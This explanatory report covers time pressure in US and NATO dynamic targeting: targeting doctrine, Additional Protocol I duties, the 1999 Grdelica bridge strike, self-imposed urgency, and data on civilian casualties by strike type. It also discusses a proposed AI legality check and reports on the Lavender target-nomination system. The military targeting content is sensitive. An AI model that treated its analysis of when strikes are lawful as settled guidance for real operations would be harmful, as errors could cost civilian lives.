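# Time pressure in dynamic targeting and the speed of machine legality review

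## What is dynamic targeting, and where does legal review come in?

In dynamic targeting, armed forces find and strike targets they had not planned for, or had not expected, while operations are under way. This takes hours, minutes or less. Deliberate targeting takes days, weeks or months, as staffs plan strikes on known targets. In both cases, a commander decides whether to strike. In US and NATO operations, a military lawyer, called the legal adviser, tells the commander whether the strike would comply with the law of war, the rules on conduct in armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law or the law of armed conflict).

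Dynamic targeting, the more hurried kind, is also the more common. Todd Huntley, who advised US special operations task forces as a Navy lawyer between 2006 and 2016, mostly on dynamic strikes, writes in *Airstrikes, Civilian Casualties, and the Role of JAGs in the Targeting Process* (2022) that the vast majority of US targeting over the previous twenty years was dynamic. Craig Jones, a geographer who interviewed more than 60 legal advisers, commanders and other military personnel, reports in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare* (2021) that about 85% of targets in the US-led campaign against the Islamic State since 2014 had been dynamic. Jones also warns that US strike data are hard to split into the two classes, so the figure is approximate.

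The main public descriptions of the process are the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018 edition), which sets out US doctrine, and NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), which has the same six-phase structure. The detailed US procedures for dynamic strikes are in ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), which has restricted distribution. Outsiders therefore depend on the general doctrine and on accounts from people like Huntley.

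### A deliberate strike

Suppose the target is a depot that fuels an enemy's armoured units. The joint force commander, who is in charge of all the services' forces in the operation, first sets objectives and issues guidance. In the guidance, the commander ranks the kinds of target, states what forces may do to each, and names anyone who may approve targets on the commander's behalf.

The next step is target development. Analysts study the enemy's fuel supply as a system, from wells and refineries to storage tanks, and work out how much the loss of this depot would matter. That depends on how soon the shortage would reach fighting units, how large the reserves are and how long repairs would take. The analysts record their answers in an electronic folder, along with the depot's location, its function and the points a weapon should hit.

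The target may then go to the intelligence agencies for vetting. They advise whether the staff has correctly understood what the place is, but the commander doesn't have to follow their advice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff treat vetting as optional and reserve it for targets that staff could easily mistake for something else, or that may also serve civilians, because vetting everything would overload the agencies. Every candidate target goes through validation, in which a board checks it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the directives on when and how forces may fight. A target that passes goes on a target list, with or without restrictions. Hospitals, schools and religious sites go on a separate no-strike list.

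Staff then choose a weapon, a step the military calls weaponeering. They calculate which munition, and how many, would have the wanted effect on that part of the target. A collateral damage estimate accompanies this choice and gives a structured forecast of the civilian harm a given weapon would cause at a given place. NATO has no method of its own for this estimate and uses the American one. Certified analysts assess how close the target is to non-military buildings and people, then model changes to the weapon, method or time of attack to reduce the expected harm.

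Huntley points out that the estimate is not designed to account for civilians who wander into the area unexpectedly or for secondary explosions, a significant omission when the target is a fuel depot. The estimate also does not settle whether the strike is lawful. The Joint Chiefs rule out deciding on casualty numbers alone, and the commander still has to judge proportionality, meaning whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. If the estimate exceeds the limits for the theatre, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

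The commander then approves, rejects or amends a prioritised list of targets, and subordinate headquarters issue the orders. Crews plan and carry out the mission, and analysts assess the result.

Legal review happens more than once in this cycle. The Joint Chiefs of Staff have the legal adviser (in US forces a judge advocate, or JAG) review the selection of targets and, later, the assignment of forces to them. When the United States accepted the NATO doctrine, it recorded a reservation restating that its own rules require intelligence, operations and legal staff to review targets. NATO wants its lawyers involved from the start, expects them to ask for more intelligence when they need it, and calls for formal records of the decisions and any advice given.

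### A dynamic strike

A dynamic strike takes place in the fifth phase of the same cycle, mission planning and execution, usually within the current 24-hour period of operations. The objectives, priorities and rules of engagement already exist. Six steps remain, which the military abbreviates to F2T2EA: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The target might be, for example, a truck-mounted missile launcher that a drone has just detected on a road.

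1. **Find.** Staff decide whether the object deserves attention. They may pursue it at once, pass it to the deliberate planners, keep looking, or discard it and perhaps add it to the no-strike list.
2. **Fix.** Operators point more sensors at the launcher to establish exactly where it is and to identify it positively. Staff also estimate how long it will stay exposed, and that estimate becomes the deadline for everything after it.
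3. **Track.** Sensors follow the launcher. If operators lose it, they go back to fixing it, or even to finding it again.
4. **Target.** Staff validate the target, choose a weapon, estimate the collateral damage and put the options to whoever holds the authority to approve the strike. That person decides.
5. **Engage.** The order goes to the crew, who keep checking the target's identity until they fire and while the attack lasts.
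6. **Assess.** Analysts make a first estimate of the damage and may recommend a second strike.

Formally, legal review comes at the start of the "target" step, when operations staff check the launcher against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that this step can take a long time because it has many requirements, so they let staff begin it before the earlier steps are finished.

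In practice a good legal adviser speaks before that. Huntley worked in a strike cell, a team in an operations centre that is on duty around the clock and includes intelligence analysts, weapons specialists and a lawyer. Much of the job was asking questions about identification, which belongs to the "fix" step, such as how recently the information had come in, how reliable the source was, and what connected the person or building to the enemy. Huntley would ask the staff for "specific and articulable facts" and found that making an analyst explain a conclusion aloud either confirmed it or exposed a gap. Later, when the team was considering the weapon and the collateral damage estimate, the questions were whether a different weapon, or a different way of using it, could still achieve the commander's aim with less harm to civilians, and whether the commander had yet to take some feasible precaution,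 meaning a practicable step to verify the target or spare civilians.

None of this works if the lawyer arrives at the last moment. In Huntley's view, a lawyer who advises without knowing the mission and the intelligence is guessing, and one who sits in an office waiting for questions has failed.

Huntley describes deliberate and dynamic targeting as the same analysis, done with less time and fewer resources in the dynamic case. Staff vet deliberate strikes over several weeks or months, but sometimes identify and carry out dynamic ones within hours or minutes. With a deliberate target, they can watch for longer, request more intelligence and choose from a wider range of weapons. With a dynamic target, they have to use what is available. If nobody has already collected information on how civilians move about the area, the collateral damage estimate will lack it. The Joint Chiefs similarly ask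 for the same general rigour in both cases but accept that staff may know a dynamic target in less detail. Staff therefore ask the same questions about both kinds of target, but can have much less evidence for their answers when the target is dynamic.

The two processes also mix, so a strike decided and carried out in one night can draw on weeks or months of preparation. US doctrine gives an example from the Sami Ghar mountains of Afghanistan in September 2003. The task force had chosen its target in advance, used several kinds of intelligence to establish a pattern in the target's activity, and broadcast radio messages telling civilians to keep away. When intelligence located the target outside a remote village one night, staff immediately used aerial imagery to assess the likely collateral damage and cleared an AC-130 gunship to fire.

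Mark Odom, however, reports in *Deliberate versus Dynamic Targeting* that US Army divisions in large training exercises uniformly throw out their deliberate plan on the day of execution and strike what they find. Odom, a retired brigadier general who mentors staffs in such exercises, complains that doctrine draws no clear line between the two processes. It is unclear, for example, whether a strike is still deliberate if a sensor finds a listed target several kilometres from its planned location. The distinction matters for legal review because a collateral damage estimate holds for a particular weapon at a particular place. If either changes, the earlier approval covers only part of the strike actually carried out.

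### Time-sensitive targets and self-defence strikes

Some targets get their own fast lane. A time-sensitive target is one the commander has ranked as needing an immediate response, because it is dangerous or will soon be gone. The Joint Chiefs' examples include mobile ballistic missiles, a ship carrying weapons of mass destruction towards the force, and a sought-after enemy leader whose location has just come to light. Only the joint force commander may put a target in this class, and doing so means accepting a higher risk for the sake of speed. (A "sensitive" target is something else: one that needs approval from the President or the Secretary of Defense.)

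Most of the speed in dynamic targeting comes from decisions made earlier. NATO has its commanders draw up a matrix for time-sensitive targets before operations begin. For each kind of target, the matrix lists the desired effect, who may approve a strike, how much collateral damage is acceptable and how much risk the commander will take. When a target appears, staff look up its row. NATO also lists "timely access" to a legal adviser among the conditions for success, but the cell that runs these strikes only has to include fires, intelligence and targeting experts, so the lawyer must be within reach but doesn't have to be in the room.

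A self-defence strike targets someone who is attacking friendly forces or showing intent to attack them. It is the fastest kind of strike and has the fewest procedural checks. Huntley classes it as a form of dynamic targeting with a different justification. The formal collateral damage estimate is often not required. Instead, someone on the ground with special training, such as a joint terminal attack controller (a soldier qualified to direct aircraft on to targets), may make a shorter, less technically rigorous estimate. The highest-ranking person present may call in a strike that would otherwise need a general's approval. That person has no lawyer alongside, although there is usually one in the operations centre that coordinates the aircraft.

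The legal duties still apply, including proportionality and feasible precautions. Belgium entered a reservation to the NATO doctrine on this point, objecting that a diagram in it seemed to place part of self-defence outside the law of armed conflict.

A claim of self-defence is harder to judge when it rests on hostile intent than when troops are being shot at. A former officer told the *New York Times* that, under the definition in use, a car driving some miles from friendly troops could in some cases become a target. Huntley would have wanted more evidence before anyone fired, such as an intercepted conversation showing that fighters in the car were on their way to an attack, or a record of the car leaving a known bomb factory. The same newspaper accused special operations personnel of labelling strikes as self-defence to avoid the restrictions on other strikes. Huntley calls the accusation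 troubling, but argues that a large number of self-defence strikes does not prove abuse when an enemy has no marked bases and fights from civilian buildings.

The Secretary of Defense or the President must first authorise strikes in defence of partner forces. The information for these strikes often comes from the partners, with no US troops present to check it. NATO has a further category, the combat engagement, for fighting outside self-defence that is too immediate even for the dynamic process.

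### The lawyer advises, the commander decides

The commander makes the targeting decision and is responsible for keeping it within the law. The legal adviser does not approve targets and has no veto.

Lawyers began working in these rooms fairly recently. Jones recounts that during the Vietnam War they were literally locked out of the rooms where officers chose air targets. After US troops killed more than 300 civilians at My Lai in 1968, an Army investigation named poor training in the laws of war among the causes, and the Pentagon set up a programme to involve lawyers in operations. A 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, then required states to have legal advisers available to commanders "when necessary", without defining when that was. The Gulf War of 1990–91 was the first in which lawyers systematically advised on air targets. By the time of the wars in Iraq and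 Afghanistan, they worked around the clock at the air operations centre in Qatar, where the military moved their sleeping quarters closer to the operations floor so they could reach it within minutes.

Legal advisers can have more or less influence in practice than their formal role suggests. Commanders were told to expect advice, but they often asked the advisers Jones interviewed for something closer to permission, a yes or no on whether to go ahead. One adviser spoke of an "almost divine power" to make a commander hesitate. But Jones also documents a strike in Afghanistan that a commander wanted to carry out despite clear legal advice that nobody had positively identified the target and that children were present. The vehicles turned out to be carrying civilians. In dynamic strikes, the adviser may also be absent, asleep or busy with another operation when a decision is needed.

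The exchange can be very short, as it sometimes was at a special operations task force in Baghdad during the war against the Islamic State. The task force's lawyers, attack controllers and other specialists each held a table tennis paddle, green on one side and red on the other. When every paddle showed green, the commander authorised the strike. "Sometimes it took seconds," an official who worked there told Jones. That was the time taken for the final vote on strikes that already had to meet set criteria, and it does not include the time spent gathering the facts behind each vote.

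When a decision must be made within seconds, there is no time for a vote. A gun such as the US Navy's Phalanx, which defends ships against incoming missiles, can detect, track and fire on its own once the crew has put it in automatic mode. People settle the legal questions in advance by deciding where and when to switch that mode on and which objects the system may fire at. This is easier than for most strikes, because a missile in flight is plainly a weapon and has nobody aboard. The remaining danger is that the system mistakes an aircraft for a missile, and commanders have to weigh that risk before they switch on automatic mode.

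| Time available | Typical target | Who reviews the strike | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks or months | A military base or fuel depot on a target list | A targeting board with its legal adviser; intelligence agencies for doubtful cases | Nothing |
| Hours | A building that fighters have just begun to use | The strike cell, including its legal adviser | Time for outside vetting and a full target folder; some of the choice of weapons |
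| Minutes | A mobile missile launcher about to move, or gunmen firing on troops | The legal adviser in the operations centre, if within reach | Long observation and extra intelligence; in self-defence, often the formal collateral damage estimate |
| Seconds | A missile flying at a ship | Nobody reviews the single shot; commanders and lawyers have set the rules beforehand | Legal advice on the individual case |

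The rows are approximate. A launcher that staff strike within minutes may have had its own entry in a time-sensitive target matrix for months, while a building they strike after several hours may have had no preparation.

### The machine legality check

A machine legality check is an AI system's judgment, made before a proposed strike, on whether the strike is lawful. In a dynamic strike, it would fit most naturally in the "target" step, alongside validation and the collateral damage estimate. It would have to work from the same material as the legal adviser: the intelligence on the target, the choice of weapon, that estimate and the rules of engagement.

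Software already performs many of the tasks around that point. The Joint Chiefs of Staff urge commanders to automate steps of the targeting cycle where possible, for both deliberate and dynamic strikes, while maintaining due diligence in the analysis. Computer models help predict weapon effects and civilian harm. An automated legality check would have to go further and judge whether the evidence identifies the target with reasonable certainty and whether the predicted harm is excessive.

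Huntley's questions are a fair test of such a check. Many of them can't be answered from the file, so an analyst has to find out when a report came in, or a drone has to go back for another look. A system that returned only "lawful" or "unlawful" would leave that part of the lawyer's job undone, while one that named the missing fact would come closer to doing it. The commander would still formally make the decision, as now. Jones's interviews give some reason to doubt that this would hold in practice, since commanders in a hurry already tend to hear a lawyer's advice as a yes or a no.

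## What does the law of war require when there are only minutes to decide?

The law of war imposes the same duties on a commander with four minutes to decide as on one with four months. Some of those duties require only what is feasible, so they demand less work when time is short, but the others apply in full regardless of the deadline.

### The duties in order

Most of the duties are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, the treaty that also requires states to have legal advisers available. In the earlier example, the truck-mounted missile launcher might have stopped beside a row of houses.

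The first requirement is distinction. Under Article 48, the parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and must direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 prohibits directing attacks at civilians, except while they are taking a direct part in hostilities. Article 52 permits an attack on an object only if the object makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The launcher easily meets both conditions. One of the houses would meet them only if, for example, the crew were storing missiles in it.

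Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on the attack to do everything feasible to verify that the truck is a launcher. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing the weapon and method, to avoid harming the people in the houses or at least to minimise the harm. A smaller warhead might be enough, or the aircraft might wait until the truck drives on.

They must then refrain from any disproportionate attack, and under the Protocol only a "concrete and direct" military advantage counts in an attack's favour. Michael Schmitt, who directed a workshop of military lawyers and academics on such problems, explains in *Conflict in Gregoria and Tanaka* (2024) that "excessive" is best understood as a significant imbalance between harm and advantage. Harm that only slightly outweighs the advantage therefore does not make an attack disproportionate.

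Finally, if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, somebody must cancel or suspend the attack. The Protocol does not specify who must do this, so the duty plausibly falls on anyone who can still stop the weapon, including the crew.

The Protocol has 174 parties, but the United States and Israel are not among them. On these points, only customary law binds those two states. This is the unwritten law that develops from what states do and accept as obligatory. Schmitt compares each duty with the Red Cross's study of customary law and the US Law of War Manual, the Pentagon's main legal guide.

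| Duty | Article of the Protocol | Allowance for circumstances | Does the US Manual have it too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack only military targets, never civilians as such | 48, 51, 52 | None | Yes |
| Verify the target | 57(2)(a)(i) | "Everything feasible" | Yes, as "feasible precautions" |
| Choose weapons and methods that spare civilians | 57(2)(a)(ii) | "All feasible precautions" | Yes, without "all" |
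| Refrain from attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm | 51(5)(b), 57(2)(a)(iii) | None | Yes |
| Cancel or suspend the attack | 57(2)(b) | None, once the problem is apparent | Yes |
| Warn civilians | 57(2)(c) | "Unless circumstances do not permit" | Yes |
| Take constant care to spare civilians | 57(1) | None | Not in those terms |
| In doubt, treat the person or object as civilian | 50(1), 52(3) | None | Since 2023, in different words |

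States therefore agree on the core of the rules and disagree about the wording. An Israeli military speaker, talking in a personal capacity at a roundtable of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021), said much the same. In the speaker's view, customary law requires certain precautions of states outside the Protocol, but the exact scope of those precautions is contested. The disagreement over "constant care" matters when an attacker has caused the time pressure itself.

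### What "feasible" means, and who judges

Feasible precautions are those that are "practicable or practically possible", taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Schmitt takes this definition from the US Manual, and a 1996 treaty protocol on landmines and booby traps has almost the same wording. The circumstances include danger to the attacker and the time available to decide.

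A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia gave one of the fuller official accounts of the duty to verify targets. It called the duty "high but not absolute" and said part of it must be met long before any strike. A commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence on targets, and must direct forces to use the technical means they have to identify targets properly. Commanders and aircrew then have some discretion over which resources to use. The committee also thought that a few failures do not prove a system of precautions inadequate if it works in a very high percentage of cases.

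Under the law of war, a commander's decision is judged on the information available at the time, not on what investigators learned later. For proportionality, the tribunal committee suggested asking how a "reasonable military commander" would weigh the advantage against the harm. It recognized that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander are unlikely to assign the same values to the two. The committee expected close cases to remain arguable, but it also expected reasonable commanders to agree in many others that the harm was clearly disproportionate.

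Geoffrey Corn, a former US Army lawyer, applies the same idea to the earlier question of whether the target is military at all. His *Targeting, Command Judgment, and a Proposed Quantum of Information Component* (2012) cites a Marine battalion commander in Afghanistan who told his troops that firing a personal weapon was about a three-second decision, with one second for "Can I" and two for "Should I?" Corn proposes that the amount of information a reasonable decision requires should shift with the situation, as it does in US law on police searches, where a more serious intrusion needs stronger grounds. Under this proposal, which is not existing law, a soldier with three seconds may act reasonably on less information. But few intrusions are as serious as an air strike, so by Corn's analogy the amount of information required should start high.

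For the launcher, the precautions required would depend on the time available. With two hours, staff can watch who goes in and out of the houses, ask another agency about the truck, and wait for an aircraft with a smaller bomb. With two minutes, they can take one more look through the camera, check the no-strike list, and use whatever the nearest aircraft is carrying. In either case, they have taken all feasible precautions if they did what the time allowed.

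In the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), Megan Ezekannagha, a field artillery officer and law student, draws a similar contrast for counterfire, in which artillery shoots at enemy guns. Ezekannagha argues that when shells are already landing, the law permits reduced precautions as long as commanders judge in good faith. When a unit looks for the guns beforehand, it has more time to check, and the law requires more precautions.

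Technology can also raise the standard. Ezekannagha asks whether commanders still meet their duty to assess the available information in good faith if they fail to understand or use a system that the army has fielded to reduce uncertainty. By the same reasoning, a machine legality check could become a feasible precaution if it gave useful answers within the time available, and commanders would then need a reason to skip it.

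### What does not shrink

Article 51's rules on protecting civilians apply "in all circumstances", so even an attacker with only minutes to decide may not attack someone they know to be a civilian taking no part in the fighting.

It is less clear whether feasibility also limits the proportionality rule. Schmitt describes all the precautions, including proportionality, as subject to feasibility, and Jean-François Quéguiner's 2006 inventory of the attacker's duties also treats it as a general limit. But the text of Article 57 uses the word "feasible" only for verification and the choice of means and methods. The better reading is that time pressure affects what the commander knows but does not change the proportionality rule. A commander with two minutes to decide may badly misjudge how many people are in the houses and still act lawfully, but may not go ahead if the estimated civilian harm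 already looks excessive.

On paper, Article 50 of the Protocol requires an attacker who is in doubt about whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Article 52 has a similar presumption for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. Neither article mentions time. Suppose a drone operator sees a man digging beside a road, perhaps to plant a bomb. The operator could keep watching if there were an hour to decide, but with only a minute the doubt remains, and the operator must treat the man as a civilian. Lack of time therefore weighs against striking, which is also relevant to what a machine should do when it has no answer in time.

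Armies have never applied this literally. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, point out that the two articles allow an attack only when there is no doubt, which would contradict state practice going back to the beginnings of the principle of distinction. They accept that some level of doubt must rule out an attack, but don't specify the level because they think it depends on the situation. The diplomats who drafted Article 50 also disagreed, and some wanted a sharper presumption that soldiers would find easier to understand. Britain, which is a party to the Protocol, holds that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops or preserve the military situation.

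The United States used to reject the presumption altogether. According to a commentary in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) series, the 2015 US Manual quoted both articles and then asserted that customary international law contained no such rule. Other contributors to the series quote passages showing that the Pentagon feared a presumption would encourage fighters to hide among civilians and might demand more certainty than war allows.

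On 31 July 2023 the Pentagon changed its position and said commanders must presume that persons and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives. The Department of Defense's announcement, *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, called this a legal duty.

The two rules are closer than before, but they still differ on the digging man. The Protocol's presumption applies when doubt remains after the checking is done. The American presumption is the "starting point" for a good-faith judgment, and it gives way once the information indicates a military target. The Manual's example is an easier case, because it involves a person about whom no information suggests a combatant, whereas digging beside a road is some information. Under the Protocol as written, an operator who is still unsure must hold fire, while under the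 Manual a commander might decide in good faith that the man is laying a bomb.

The Manual gives no direction on how much information is enough to rebut the presumption, as one critic in the Lieber Institute series complains. Loren Voss, in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual* (2023), finds the change legally significant but confusing to implement. The news site The Debrief reported that the revision does not bar commanders from acting decisively when time is limited, as in high-intensity conflict, if they have assessed the information in good faith. The American rule therefore appears to allow commanders to act on less information when time is short, which the Protocol's wording does not.

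### Seconds over the Grdelica bridge

At about 11.40 a.m. on 12 April 1999, a NATO aircraft attacked a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. NATO said the bridge was part of a supply route for Serb forces in Kosovo. Two bombs hit a five-carriage passenger train that was crossing the bridge. The tribunal committee counted at least ten people killed and at least 15 injured, while Amnesty International's *NATO Intervention in Yugoslavia, "Collateral Damage" or Unlawful Killings?* gives at least 12 reported deaths.

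The crew released the first bomb from miles away and guided it by a picture on a screen about five inches across. General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, said the pilot was staring at the aim point when the train came into view with less than a second to go, too late to divert the bomb. Ekkehard Wenz, a German who wrote a technical report on the cockpit video, disputed this. He argued that the film NATO released misrepresented the speed of events, that the crew had considerably longer to react, and that a weapons officer was guiding the bomb while someone else flew the aircraft.

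The committee decided that it did not have to settle the argument. Even on Wenz's figures, the officer guiding the bomb probably had less than seven or eight seconds, in a fast aircraft with other tasks to do. In the video, the cross hairs stay on the bridge throughout, and the train becomes visible only while the bomb is in flight, although Wenz believed that the officer had deliberately aimed at the train. The committee concluded that the bridge was a legitimate military objective, that nobody had deliberately targeted the train, and that the first bomb did not provide a sufficient basis for an investigation.

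Under Article 57, the duty to cancel an attack arises when the problem "becomes apparent", and here it became apparent when there was almost no time left to act. That is a fair answer for the crew but a less complete one for the planners. The railway bridge was a fixed target, and Amnesty notes that the attack came in the middle of the day. The committee's discussion of the incident does not consider whether anyone could have checked for trains or chosen another hour, although those precautions would have had to come before the crew released the bomb.

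After the first bomb, the crew saw that the bridge was still standing. By Clark's account, the pilot believed he still had to accomplish the mission, so he circled back and aimed a second bomb at the opposite end of the bridge from where the train had come. Smoke and cloud covered the target. The train had slid forward after the first impact, and the second bomb hit parts of it as well.

By now the crew knew they had hit a train, and they had the time it took to fly round again, which was short but longer than the last seconds of a bomb's flight. Wenz estimated that the bridge was only about 50 metres long, so aiming at the other end left little margin. A second attack needed a new proportionality judgment that took the train's passengers into account, and Clark gives no reason why the bridge had to be destroyed before anyone could make that judgment. Amnesty criticised NATO for not suspending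 the attack once it was evident that the first bomb had struck civilians.

The committee split on whether the second attack involved an element of recklessness, but agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate. That decision concerned criminal law, where the offence requires intention or recklessness and negligence is not enough. It does not establish that the second attack complied with Article 57, and the text gives good reason to think it did not.

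### Urgency that the attacker creates

The second bomb was urgent only because the crew treated it as urgent. Armed forces can build the same self-imposed urgency into a whole targeting process, and lawyers disagree about whether the resulting lack of time excuses anything.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), written for UN talks that June, accepts that which precautions are feasible depends on context. But it argues that a party should not be able to excuse missing precautions by citing time pressure it created itself, such as by choosing an AI-enabled method that leaves less time for verification. One example is the Israeli military's reported use of Lavender, a system that nominated suspected members of Palestinian armed groups as targets. According to *+972 Magazine*, whose reporting Human Rights Watch relies on, officers spent around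 20 seconds on each name, in many cases only confirming that the target was male.

The opposing view is that speed is a military circumstance, and the law already takes such circumstances into account. Modern artillery fires and moves, so a force that takes an hour to return fire will hit an empty field and go on losing soldiers. Ezekannagha supplies much of the material for this argument. The US Manual takes into account "the time available to make decisions and to take precautions", and the law sets no minimum standard of precautions beyond what is feasible. Some military lawyers go further and want looser practice in large wars generally. Ezekannagha does not, and holds that AI does not change the requirements of distinction and proportionality.

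As worded, the Human Rights Watch claim is nearly circular, because everyone agrees that nothing excuses a failure to take *feasible* precautions. The two sides disagree about whether to measure feasibility before or after the attacker has used up the time.

The definition helps the military side here because it refers to all the circumstances ruling at the time and does not mention who caused them. Human Rights Watch supports its key sentence on self-imposed time pressure with academic work on AI in targeting, and cites no treaty article or judgment that states the principle outright.

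Article 57 as a whole supports the other side. It binds those who plan attacks as well as those who decide on them, and it covers the choice of methods. A procedure that allows 20 seconds per name is arguably a method, chosen when there was no hurry. The duty of "constant care" applies to the conduct of military operations in general, so it can cover the design of a targeting process too. The tribunal committee reasoned similarly when it required commanders to build an effective intelligence system in advance. On this reading, the planners are responsible for the lack of time, even if the officer at the screen really had none. The argument is weaker against the United States, which does not describe its obligations in terms of constant care, but it still has some force because the US Manual also requires feasible precautions in planning attacks.

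Both positions go too far in their pure form. Attackers sometimes have to act quickly to hit something that would otherwise kill their own people, and they are not at fault for having prepared to do so. But an army's wish for a high tempo cannot be enough by itself, because then "feasible" would mean whatever the army's procedures allowed. A more useful test is how much harm a delay would have done. Another ten minutes of observation could get people killed if a launcher is about to fire, but would do almost no harm if the target is a person on a list who will be just as easy to find tomorrow.

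The law has long dealt with urgency this way. A 1907 convention on naval bombardment let a commander act immediately when military reasons made it necessary, but still required "all due measures" to keep harm to the town as small as possible.

The law is harder to apply when no single strike is urgent but the commander argues that the overall pace of the campaign will break the enemy. That pace could count as a military consideration when deciding what is feasible. It fits less easily into proportionality, where the advantage must be concrete and direct. Even if the commander's argument about time is accepted, it affects only the duties that are limited to what is feasible. It does not change how doubt must be treated or the duty to cancel an attack.

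### Orders that are unlawful on their face

Some orders are recognisably unlawful without any investigation. The Protocol forbids ordering that there shall be no survivors (Article 40), attacking people who have surrendered or whose wounds have left them defenceless (Article 41), and attacking civilians in reprisal (Article 51). If an order states one of these aims, a reader who knows the rule can reject it as soon as they have read it, because these rules involve no balancing and more intelligence would not change the answer.

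Most proposed strikes are different, because the order looks lawful and its legality depends on facts outside it. Whether "Strike the command post in the school" is lawful depends on what is in the school, who else is there and how good the evidence is. Even when the facts are settled, weighing civilian harm against military advantage may be difficult. The tribunal committee gave two simple examples. An army may not bomb a refugee camp because people there are knitting socks for soldiers, but a farmer ploughing nearby does not protect an ammunition dump. For cases between these, the committee left several questions open, including what counts as harm, over what period and area to count it, and how much danger a commander must accept for the troops to spare civilians.

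Extra time helps mainly with this second kind of order, because staff can use it to find missing facts and argue about the weighing. A ban on killing prisoners is just as clear without the extra time.

The line between the two kinds depends partly on the order's wording. Article 42 protects a person parachuting from an aircraft in distress, but not airborne troops. "Shoot the pilot who has bailed out" is therefore unlawful on its face. "Engage the parachutist" could describe the same act, but a reviewer would have to find out who the parachutist was.

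## Do people judge strikes worse when they are hurried?

Unplanned US air strikes have caused most of the civilian deaths that investigators could trace to a type of strike, and experiments show that people make more mistakes when they have less time. It is much harder to establish how much of the harm comes from haste, because hurried strikes also tend to have the most confusing targets and the least intelligence. In some of the worst errors, people misjudged the target even though they had hours to look at it.

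### Civilian harm by type of strike

An early comparison comes from *Conduct of the Air War*, a chapter of Human Rights Watch's report *Off Target* on the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which draws on a month of investigation in the country. US staff had prepared collateral damage estimates for all the preplanned targets many months before the war. The researchers found that in most cases the bombing did little harm to civilians. The major exception was a series of strikes on Iraqi leaders. US forces planned and launched 50 of these at short notice, and none killed the intended person. The four that the researchers examined killed 42 civilians and injured dozens more. A Defense Department source said the headquarters running the war had not made adequate damage estimates for all of these strikes because of "perceived time constraints".

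The same chapter also contains evidence against blaming haste alone. Iraqi troops in the field were emerging targets too, yet the researchers found no civilian casualties from air strikes on them except where aircraft dropped cluster bombs. The leadership strikes, by contrast, hit densely populated neighbourhoods. Analysts often located the target from a satellite phone whose position was accurate only to within 100 metres, an area of about three hectares, and nobody could be certain who was holding the phone. A proper damage estimate would have shown how many people lived there, which might have stopped the strike, but not which house the leader was in or whether he was there.

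*Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a lessons paper by Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis at the US Joint Staff, repeats the contrast between planned and time-sensitive strikes in Iraq. It adds little evidence, because its author could find no Pentagon assessment of the casualties and relied on the Human Rights Watch report.

Human Rights Watch's *Troops in Contact* (2008) used a database of every reported air strike in Afghanistan from November 2005 to July 2008. The bomb counts came from US Air Force summaries, and the death counts came from UN and Afghan monitors, a safety office for aid groups, hospitals and the press. The report counted 116 civilians killed in 13 bombings in 2006 and 321 killed in 22 bombings in 2007. Only two of these 35 bombings, one in each year, were planned. Many of the 33 unplanned bombings supported ground troops under attack.

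The ratio of 33 to 2 compares numbers of deadly strikes, but the risk also depends on how many strikes of each type there were. If 85% of the strikes were unplanned, the share Jones reported for the later campaign against the Islamic State, an unplanned strike would have been about three times as likely to kill civilians as a planned one. If the share was 94%, there would be no difference. The estimate is also fragile because it depends on only two deadly planned strikes. At the 85% share, reclassifying one bombing would change the multiple from three to roughly two or six, depending on which way it was reclassified.

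Later official reviews were larger but did not fill this gap. The Joint Staff's 2018 review covered US operations in the Middle East and Africa between 2015 and 2017. Nuhanovic Foundation's *Pentagon; Review of Civilian Casualties resulting from United States operations* summarises the heavily redacted text. The reviewers concluded that most civilians are harmed because they are near a genuine target or because somebody mistakes them for the enemy. They considered the procedures for identifying targets sound. According to The Soufan Center, they also found that letting lower-ranking commanders approve strikes was not a major factor in the rise in casualties during the campaign against the Islamic State. That finding matters here because delegation is one of the main ways armed forces speed up approval.

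Two members of the study group objected in a footnote that a study based on interviews is unlikely to find mistaken identifications, since the people who make them generally don't know it. This seriously weakens any finding that the identification process works well. Just Security criticised the review as too narrow to determine the main causes of the deaths.

RAND, a research organisation that often works for the Pentagon, published two studies in 2022. In the broader one, *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, McNerney, Tarini and colleagues (2022) interviewed more than 80 people and analysed a random sample from the more than 3,000 military records they collected. They studied how the Pentagon assesses and responds to harm, so they did not set out to compare types of strike, but they did show how unreliable the underlying casualty counts are. Outside sources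 had reported 58% of the civilian casualties that the Pentagon identified between 2015 and 2017. For the 2017 battle of Raqqa, in Syria, the US-led coalition accepted responsibility for 240 dead and wounded, while a group of non-governmental organisations estimated between 774 and 1,600 casualties.

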